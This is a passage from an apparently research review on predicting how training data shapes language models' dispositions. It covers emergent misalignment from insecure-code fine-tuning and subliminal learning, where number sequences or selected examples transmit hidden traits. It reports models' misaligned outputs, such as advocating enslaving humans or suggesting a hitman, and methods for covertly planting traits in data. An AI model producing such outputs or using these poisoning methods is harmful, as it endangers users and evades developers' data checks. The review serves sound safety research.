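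Developers can keep a model's weights close to their pretrained values during fine-tuning by penalizing the distance between them. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. On a sentiment task, a penalty of strength 10 reduced the distance from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. The gap between the real and the linearized model's outputs fell less, from 2.79 to 2.30, and a weak penalty of 0.5 increased it to 3.33.

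They then used the kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues, to forecast performance. They calculated it from 32 training examples. Across four tasks, a lower condition number was associated with higher accuracy. For a large set of Yelp reviews, the calculation took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. But four tasks are few, and on film reviews, changing which weights were trained moved the condition number from 9.6 to 5,899 while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

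A more basic limitation for forecasting dispositions is that this statistic depends on the gradients of the model's outputs and not on the labels. Reversing every label would leave it unchanged, so it can't distinguish data that teach flattery from data that teach honesty.

### The first step as a forecast

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried a gradient forecast that does include the answers. The experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow flaw, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. For each of a set of unrelated questions, Nadaf measured the difference in log probability between a misaligned and an aligned answer. The forecast was the rate at which this difference would change along the first update.

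Nadaf then fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and measured the margins at six points up to step 375. The forecast correlated with the margins' actual movement at 0.77 to 0.80. The slope of the relation was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375, so the movement the forecast captured was essentially complete by step 20.

The forecasts are good at predicting which questions' answers will change most, but a developer usually wants to compare datasets. Nadaf calculated forecasts for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material. The two correlated at 0.99 across groups of questions, so they mostly measured how easily the model's answers to each question change. The forecast for ordinary chat data even pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the one for insecure code. A judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of free answers as misaligned after training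 on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, which is the opposite of the expected order.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that a model's activity on the evaluation questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict its alignment scores on those questions after fine-tuning. Forecasts that seem to come from the training data may therefore partly reflect the evaluation questions.

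### Adding and removing examples

Data attribution estimates how a trained model would have differed if some examples had been missing from its training data. In linear regression, removing examples changes the covariance matrix Σ and the input-output correlation c, and the new weights are $\Sigma^{-1}c$. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) looked for a similarly accurate method for deep networks.

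They give each training example a weight $w_i$ in the loss, with 1 for including it and 0 for leaving it out. Let f be any number measured on the trained model, such as its loss on a test question. The estimate for a model trained without a set S of examples is then

$$f_{\text{without }S} \approx f - \sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

Removing three examples with derivatives of 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02, for instance, should lower f by 0.04. The derivatives have to account for every training step, because a change at step 1 affects all the gradients that follow. Earlier methods approximated these derivatives, while Ilyas and Engstrom calculate them exactly by working backwards through the whole training run.

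They tested the estimates by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B trained on instructions and answers, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The method could also be used to study dispositions, for example by choosing f to be the log probability of a flattering answer.

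These are some of the most accurate predictions in the field, but they cover a narrow case. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed, which removes the seed variation that made 100 copies of BERT disagree. Leaving out 1% of a dataset is also a small change compared with switching to a different dataset. The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data don't change the result abruptly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, although one can often construct a smooth version. A straight-line estimate could easily have missed the jump in the modular arithmetic experiment, where removing a single sum raised accuracy from zero to 98%.

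The main limitation is that the calculation requires a completed training run, so a developer can't use it to predict problems before the first run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that computing such derivatives for a large run takes about as much compute as the training itself. Once a developer has them, they can estimate the effect of removing any set of examples without retraining, which can help them improve the next version of the dataset.

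### Projecting data onto a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, used an average of the model's activity instead of its gradients. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right:

1. Give the model prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that suppress it, and collect its answers.
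2. Have a judge model discard answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behaviour.
3. Average the model's internal activity over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other.

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. To make a forecast, one runs the training data through the model and projects its average activity onto this vector. If the vector were (0.6, 0.8), a dataset with an average activity of (2, 1) would score 2.0 and one with (1, 0.5) would score 1.0. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that such projections predicted how far a trait shifted after fine-tuning.

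The projection's arithmetic is as simple as that of an input-output correlation. But both the vector and the activity come from a trained network, so the projection is not a data statistic in the sense that a covariance matrix or a word count is.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast a model's dispositions without first choosing a trait direction. They averaged an untuned model's activity at the last token of each training example, added a multiple of this average to the model's activity on test questions, and recorded the answers. The training data looked harmless but carried hidden preferences, an effect known as subliminal learning. Keyword searches and a language model that read the data detected none of these preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

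| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast had the right direction in three of four cases. It came close for pandas and the UK, greatly underestimated the change for Reagan, and missed the collapse for New York. Wang and colleagues chose the best result from a range of multiples, so the close matches may partly reflect that choice. Still, the average revealed something that reading the data did not, and the calculation took less than eight minutes, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for fine-tuning. Every example in these datasets carried the preference, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder to forecast from.

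### Forecasts from reading the dataset

Another approach is to have a language model read the data and forecast what a model would learn from it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* by fine-tuning 17 models on 32 datasets and measuring 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy, with 200 multiple-choice questions each. For every combination, the forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would raise the failure rate by more than harmless fine-tuning does.

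The final test used 426 combinations, with datasets the forecaster had not seen and five models stronger than those it had learned from. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a case where the failure appeared gets a higher forecast than one where it did not, for which guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model itself | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, simply asked | 0.48–0.65 |
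| Open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the same four signals | 0.801 |

The forecaster uses four signals. The first is how often the failure mode appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, and the second is the target model's own failure rate before training. For the other two, GPT-5 searches the dataset and reports anything that might corrupt a model, and a reader model scores how coherently the data push towards each failure mode. These two signals are the score for the failure in question and the highest score for any failure.

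The highest score was more informative than the score for the specific failure. It correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that appeared, and the regression relied on it almost entirely. The forecaster is therefore better at recognizing that a dataset will cause failures than at predicting which ones. Its probabilities were fairly accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for a constant forecast of 22%, which is roughly how often the failure appeared.

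Multiple-choice questions are a weak measure of a model's dispositions, because a model that picks a bad answer from a list doesn't necessarily behave badly in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their signals to remove suspicious examples from a public collection of chats, which produced the lowest or joint-lowest failure rates on the multiple-choice questions in all four models they tried. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, fine-tuning on the filtered data raised a misalignment score by 0.09, compared with 0.13 without filtering, but the error bars overlapped.

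This forecast depends less on the target model than the other fine-tuning forecasts do. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model, and that the target's failure rate was a poor predictor by itself. The forecaster still needs a record of many earlier runs and another trained model to read the text. The target can also matter more than their result suggests, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

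Forecasts of ordinary performance face a similar choice of inputs. *TuneAhead* (2026) learns from past runs to predict a fine-tuned model's score from its dataset and settings. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) separates predictors that use only information available before fine-tuning from those that need the first part of the run. Even the predictors in the first group use measures of how well the data suit the model. A good score also reveals little about dispositions, since a model can learn the intended task and an unwanted habit at the same time.

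### Changing the pretraining mixture

The share of a pretraining corpus that describes AI systems behaving well or badly can be measured without a trained model, and pretraining experiments can test whether it predicts a model's dispositions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, they removed most of that text using a list of blocked terms. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. One model's documents showed the systems choosing well, and the other's showed them choosing badly.

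They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it an aligned and a misaligned option in each of thousands of scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to only some of the scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any further training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with similar documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
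| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Changing 1% of the data made a large difference, and the benefit of the documents about aligned AI extended to scenarios they didn't cover. The documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect that didn't extend to other scenarios. Adding good examples helped more than removing the existing text about AI, so the effect isn't simply proportional to the amount of negative text.

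Tice and colleagues then trained all the models to follow instructions and prefer safe answers. With a prompt that also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one, whereas a forecast based on the share of such documents would have predicted that it would do worse. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

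The experiment shows that pretraining text can cause a disposition, which a correlation across existing models could not show, but it doesn't provide a formula for forecasting one. Each kind of synthetic document was tested at only one dose, so the results can't be used to predict the effect of a 0.1% or 5% dose. The error bars cover variation across eight prompt wordings, not repeated training runs, so they don't measure how much the outcome depends on the random seed.

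A topic's share of the training data also doesn't measure when the documents appear or what form they take. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the aligned documents only in the last tenth of training, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites a growing body of work on the importance of timing. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents that encourage compassion for animals with question-and-answer pairs of similar content. The hypothesis is that the documents will change a model's values more broadly. If that is right, two corpora with the same share of a topic could produce different dispositions.

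### Forecasting before any training

The gradient and activity methods can't be applied unchanged at the start of pretraining. In a network with random weights, the kernel reflects the architecture, the random draw and the surface form of the text, so it doesn't capture the similarity between flattery about a poem and flattery about a business plan. The network also has no sycophancy direction to project onto. Forecasts for fine-tuning rely on the pretrained model for this knowledge and predict only how its dispositions will change.

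Forecasting may not require a finished model, though. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors throughout the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They could extract some after only 0.22% of the run, and adding these early vectors to the finished model's activations still changed its behaviour in the expected way. A developer might therefore train a model briefly, then use it to examine the rest of the corpus. Nobody has shown that this works as a forecast. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, and the direction for humour had barely formed by the end of the run.

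A developer could also have an existing language model read and rate the pretraining corpus, as Chen and colleagues did with fine-tuning data. Learning how the ratings relate to outcomes would be difficult, because it would require many training runs. Chen and colleagues' benchmark contains over 5,000 outcomes, but these came from short runs on datasets of about 1,000 examples. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

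Word co-occurrence counts can be calculated without training a model, but they might reveal little about its dispositions. One could use a co-occurrence matrix to calculate how strongly a corpus associates "AI" with "deceive", and the resulting geometry of word embeddings. Tice and colleagues' two sets of documents, for example, both describe AI systems facing the same choices, and each document also explains why the AI rejected the other option. Documents about an AI that deceives its developers would therefore contain many of the same word pairs as documents about one that refuses to, yet the two sets moved the models in opposite directions.

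## Cases where the training data gave no visible warning

Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents described AI systems and the choices they faced. But in two other lines of experiments, models fine-tuned on only computer code or only numbers acquired dispositions that the data never mentioned. These experiments are the best argument against forecasting a model's dispositions from its training data.

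### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment first appeared in a 2025 preprint. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment and extend it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained only code, which had a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

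It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

Two of the controls changed one half of the data at a time:

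| Training data | User's request | Code in the answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary | Flawed | Yes |
| Secure code | Ordinary | Sound | No |
| Insecure code on request | Asks for flaws, for example for teaching | Flawed | No |

A model trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content.

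The secure-code set has the same requests as the insecure-code set, and the third set has the same flawed code, so neither the requests alone nor the code alone can explain the result. Only the insecure-code set combines an ordinary request with flawed code. A useful statistic therefore has to depend on both together.

Counting words like "vulnerability" in the requests would easily separate the first dataset from the third. Predicting that this difference will affect advice about marriage is much harder. Nothing in the coding data connects the two, so the connection has to come from pretraining.

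The code did give some warning, because a reviewer who knows about security would notice the flaws. But the reviewer would have no obvious reason to expect the damage to spread so far.

The contrast between the datasets also depends on the model. In Nadaf's experiment with a Qwen model, the teaching version produced slightly more misalignment than the plain one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent misalignment only in open models with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues are less optimistic about early stopping, because misalignment and coding skill overlapped during training in their 32-billion-parameter model.

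### Why a narrow flaw might spread

One explanation is that the model already has features for harmful characters, and fine-tuning strengthens them. In a 2025 analysis summarized by Betley and colleagues, Miles Wang and others used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into many features. They found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Persona vectors provide similar evidence.

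This doesn't explain why training changes the model's behavior beyond making it write bad code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different narrow flaws converge on a shared direction for general misalignment. They argue that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one and reaches a lower loss.

A small linear model shows how this could happen. Suppose a pretrained model has a feature for harmful answers in general, active with strength 1 in both coding and ordinary conversation. It also has a feature specific to flawed code, with strength 0.3. Fine-tuning must raise the score for flawed code by 3.

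Starting from zero, gradient descent gives the features weights proportional to their strengths, about 2.75 and 0.83. Together they raise the score for flawed code by 3, but the general feature also raises the score for harmful answers in ordinary conversation by 2.75. If the user had asked for flawed code, the general feature would barely help predict the answer, so its weight would stay small.

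On this account, the strengths of the two features are properties of the pretrained model, so training on the same code could cause broad damage in one model and narrow damage in another.

Betley and colleagues also found misalignment in a pretrained model with no training as an assistant, so the connection between bad code and bad advice doesn't require safety training. Because this model answered everything with code, they had to embed their questions in the code of a web application, and they treat the exact rates with caution for that reason.

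Training data without code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue number sequences, and removed the instruction from the resulting 14,927 examples. A model fine-tuned on these numbers gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data. Numbers from a model given no instruction, or told to be helpful, had almost no effect. A careful reader might still have been suspicious, because the data often contained numbers such as 666 and 911.

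### Numbers that transmit a preference

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the numbers have no such associations. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, without mentioning cats.
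4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and collected 2,000 answers per condition. The model named the cat in 3.1% of answers before fine-tuning. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference did so in 2.9% of answers, and a student trained on numbers from the teacher that preferred cats did so in 91.1%.

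The transfer works mainly when teacher and student come from the same starting model. Li and colleagues tested this with small networks that classify handwritten digits and have extra outputs with no assigned task. They trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher classified 75.2% of real digits correctly, without having seen a digit or a label. A student with different starting weights got 9.5%, no better than guessing.

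### The theorem for one small step

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why the starting weights matter. In it, a teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step also reduces the teacher's loss, or leaves it the same if the teacher's step didn't change any of the imitated outputs.

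Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the proof. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the imitated outputs change with each weight, measured at the shared start. The teacher's outputs have moved by about JΔ. With the squared error and learning rate η, the student's step is therefore

$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

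Since Δ points in the direction that reduces the teacher's loss fastest, a student step with a positive component along Δ reduces that loss too.

For example, suppose a model has two weights. Its score for answering "cat" rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and 2 per unit of the second, while its output on a number prompt rises by 2 and 1. A teacher that moves by 0.1 × (1, 2) to raise its cat score also raises its number output by 0.4. A student with the same starting weights and a learning rate of 0.1, trained only on the teacher's number output, moves by 0.1 × 0.4 × (2, 1) = (0.08, 0.04). This raises the student's cat score by 0.16.

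A different model trained on the same number target also starts 0.4 below it. Its number output changes with the weights at the same rates as before, but its cat score changes at rates (−2, 1). Its weights change by the same (0.08, 0.04), so its cat score falls by 0.12.

The signs are opposite because the neural tangent kernel between the cat question and the number prompt is (1, 2)·(2, 1) = 4 in the first model and (−2, 1)·(2, 1) = −3 in the second. The teacher's preference affects the numbers through the teacher's kernel, and the numbers affect the student's preference through the student's kernel, which Li and colleagues describe as a chained kernel. When the teacher and student share a start, the effect is proportional to 4 × 4, a square, so it can't be negative. With different starts, it is proportional to 4 × (−3). The numbers alone therefore can't determine whether a student will come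 to like cats.

### After the first step

The theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps help, because J changes as the student's weights move. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed whole training runs of the digit experiment with 100 random seeds. The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit classification at 78% of the steps. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was only 0.0075, yet the students reached 55.3% accuracy on average.

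When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the students learned to match the extra outputs just as well as before. This is good evidence that a tiny but persistent alignment causes the transfer, at least in these small networks.

The theorem also does not determine how large the effect will be. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students only to match the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Small convolutional networks transmitted almost none of the confusion, while a narrow fully connected network transmitted about 41% of it. Zhang and Chen could explain this ranking by calculating how much of the relevant weight change was visible in the digit outputs. The calculation requires both the starting weights and the teacher's final weights.

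### Reading the numbers with the starting model

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number occurs or which ones occur together in an answer. The signal must therefore depend on their order, so it wouldn't show up in simple frequency or co-occurrence counts.

Schrodi and colleagues found much of the signal in divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. According to the summary of this result by Nief, Fu and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), leaving these tokens out of training eliminates the effect. The tokens look like any other digits, and finding them requires running the model with different preferences.

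In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) could forecast which preferences would transfer. They measured how the instruction to love an animal changes the model's average activity, then added this difference, called a steering vector, to the activity of the original model. Across 16 animals, the steering vector's effect on the model's answers correlated at 0.75 with the student's later preference. The vectors for four animals had no effect, and the preferences for those animals did not transfer.

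This forecast requires the starting model and the instruction, but not the numbers. It also has exceptions, such as the peacock vector, which steered the model strongly even though the preference appeared only after ten passes through the training data, not after two. Steering also helps explain why transfer between models fails. A vector from OLMo made that model worse at predicting the numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

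Although the signal is in the numbers, the experiments need thousands of examples because the randomness in the teacher's choice of tokens obscures it. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a teacher by adding a known vector to a model's activations, then trained a student to recover it. When the student saw the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, a few hundred sequences were enough to recover the vector almost exactly. When it saw only the tokens the teacher had chosen, recovery was much less accurate, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

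Their mathematics is close to that of the two-input linear model. The student's first step points along FΔ, where Δ is now the teacher's vector and F measures how strongly each direction affects the model's predictions on number prompts. Further steps gradually undo the distortion by F, just as the linear model's weights moved from the direction of c to that of $\Sigma^{-1}c$. But F depends on the starting model as well as the prompts, so unlike Σ, it isn't a statistic of the data alone.

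Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable channel. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank correction to each weight matrix. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when given the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% when given no system prompt.

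Blank and colleagues likewise found the effect in language models only with LoRA, and it appeared with the Adam optimizer but not with plain gradient descent. But the effect isn't purely an artifact of LoRA, because it appears without LoRA in the digit experiments. Forecasts for language models evidently have to account for the training settings as well as the data and the starting model.

### Scoring ordinary examples

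Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, looked for hidden effects in existing data. They used a preference dataset, in which each prompt x has a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. Given a system prompt s, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, they score each example by how much s strengthens a model's preference for r⁺:

$$\big[\log p(r^+\mid x,s) - \log p(r^-\mid x,s)\big] - \big[\log p(r^+\mid x) - \log p(r^-\mid x)\big].$$

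For example, suppose two English responses each have a log probability of −40 without the instruction. With it, the preferred response falls to −42 and the other to −43. The preferred response fell by 1 less, so the score is 1. Aden-Ali and colleagues fine-tuned students on the highest-scoring examples, without the system prompt. The students began to answer in Spanish, although the selected data contained no Spanish. The method also worked for animal preferences and an "evil ruler" persona.

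Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain that many weak correlations can add up to this effect. Suppose each example pushes the model by a vector of length 1 that has a correlation of only 0.05 with the direction for Spanish and is otherwise random. After 10,000 examples, the pushes add up to 500 along that direction and about 100 in all other directions combined, because the random parts mostly cancel. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the direction for Spanish, although no single example looks related to it.

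The explanation assumes that log probabilities can be approximated by inner products between a vector for the system prompt and a vector for the example. Syla and Li note that this structure emerges only during pretraining, so computing the score requires a pretrained model. It doesn't have to be the model that will be trained on the data, because the selected examples also affect models from other families.

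*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms this transfer for sycophancy and misalignment. It also runs the procedure in reverse with a method called SALVE, which takes a dataset and searches for a system prompt that makes the model fit it better. SALVE found prompts that revealed the hidden trait in the selected data, but almost always returned generic prompts for randomly chosen data. Wang and colleagues' activity forecasts, by contrast, rate a dataset as a whole and don't identify the responsible examples.

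### What "hidden" can mean

An effect that no human reader would notice can still be easy to measure. For example, an exclusive-or relationship among 1,000 random inputs looks like noise, but averages over three variables reveal it without a trained model.

Any effect of the data must appear in at least one statistic. If the numbers from the cat-loving teacher and the control teacher agreed in every statistic, including the frequency of each complete sequence, they would be the same dataset in a different order, and training on them would give the same results apart from chance. The student trained on the cat-loving teacher's numbers named the cat 91.1% of the time, and the control student did so 2.9% of the time, so their data almost certainly differed in some relevant way.

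Subliminal learning is hard to forecast because its effect depends on the combination of data and starting model. The starting model determines whether the difference between the two sets of numbers increases the model's preference for cats, decreases it or has no effect, so no statistic of the numbers alone can give the right forecast for every model.

This dependence is weaker for Aden-Ali and colleagues' selected examples, which work across model families, presumably because models pretrained on similar text represent the examples similarly. In emergent misalignment, the flaw is visible in the data, but how far it spreads depends on the model. A developer who has the starting model can test a dataset on it, but someone who publishes a set of numbers can't guarantee that it is harmless for every model that might train on it.
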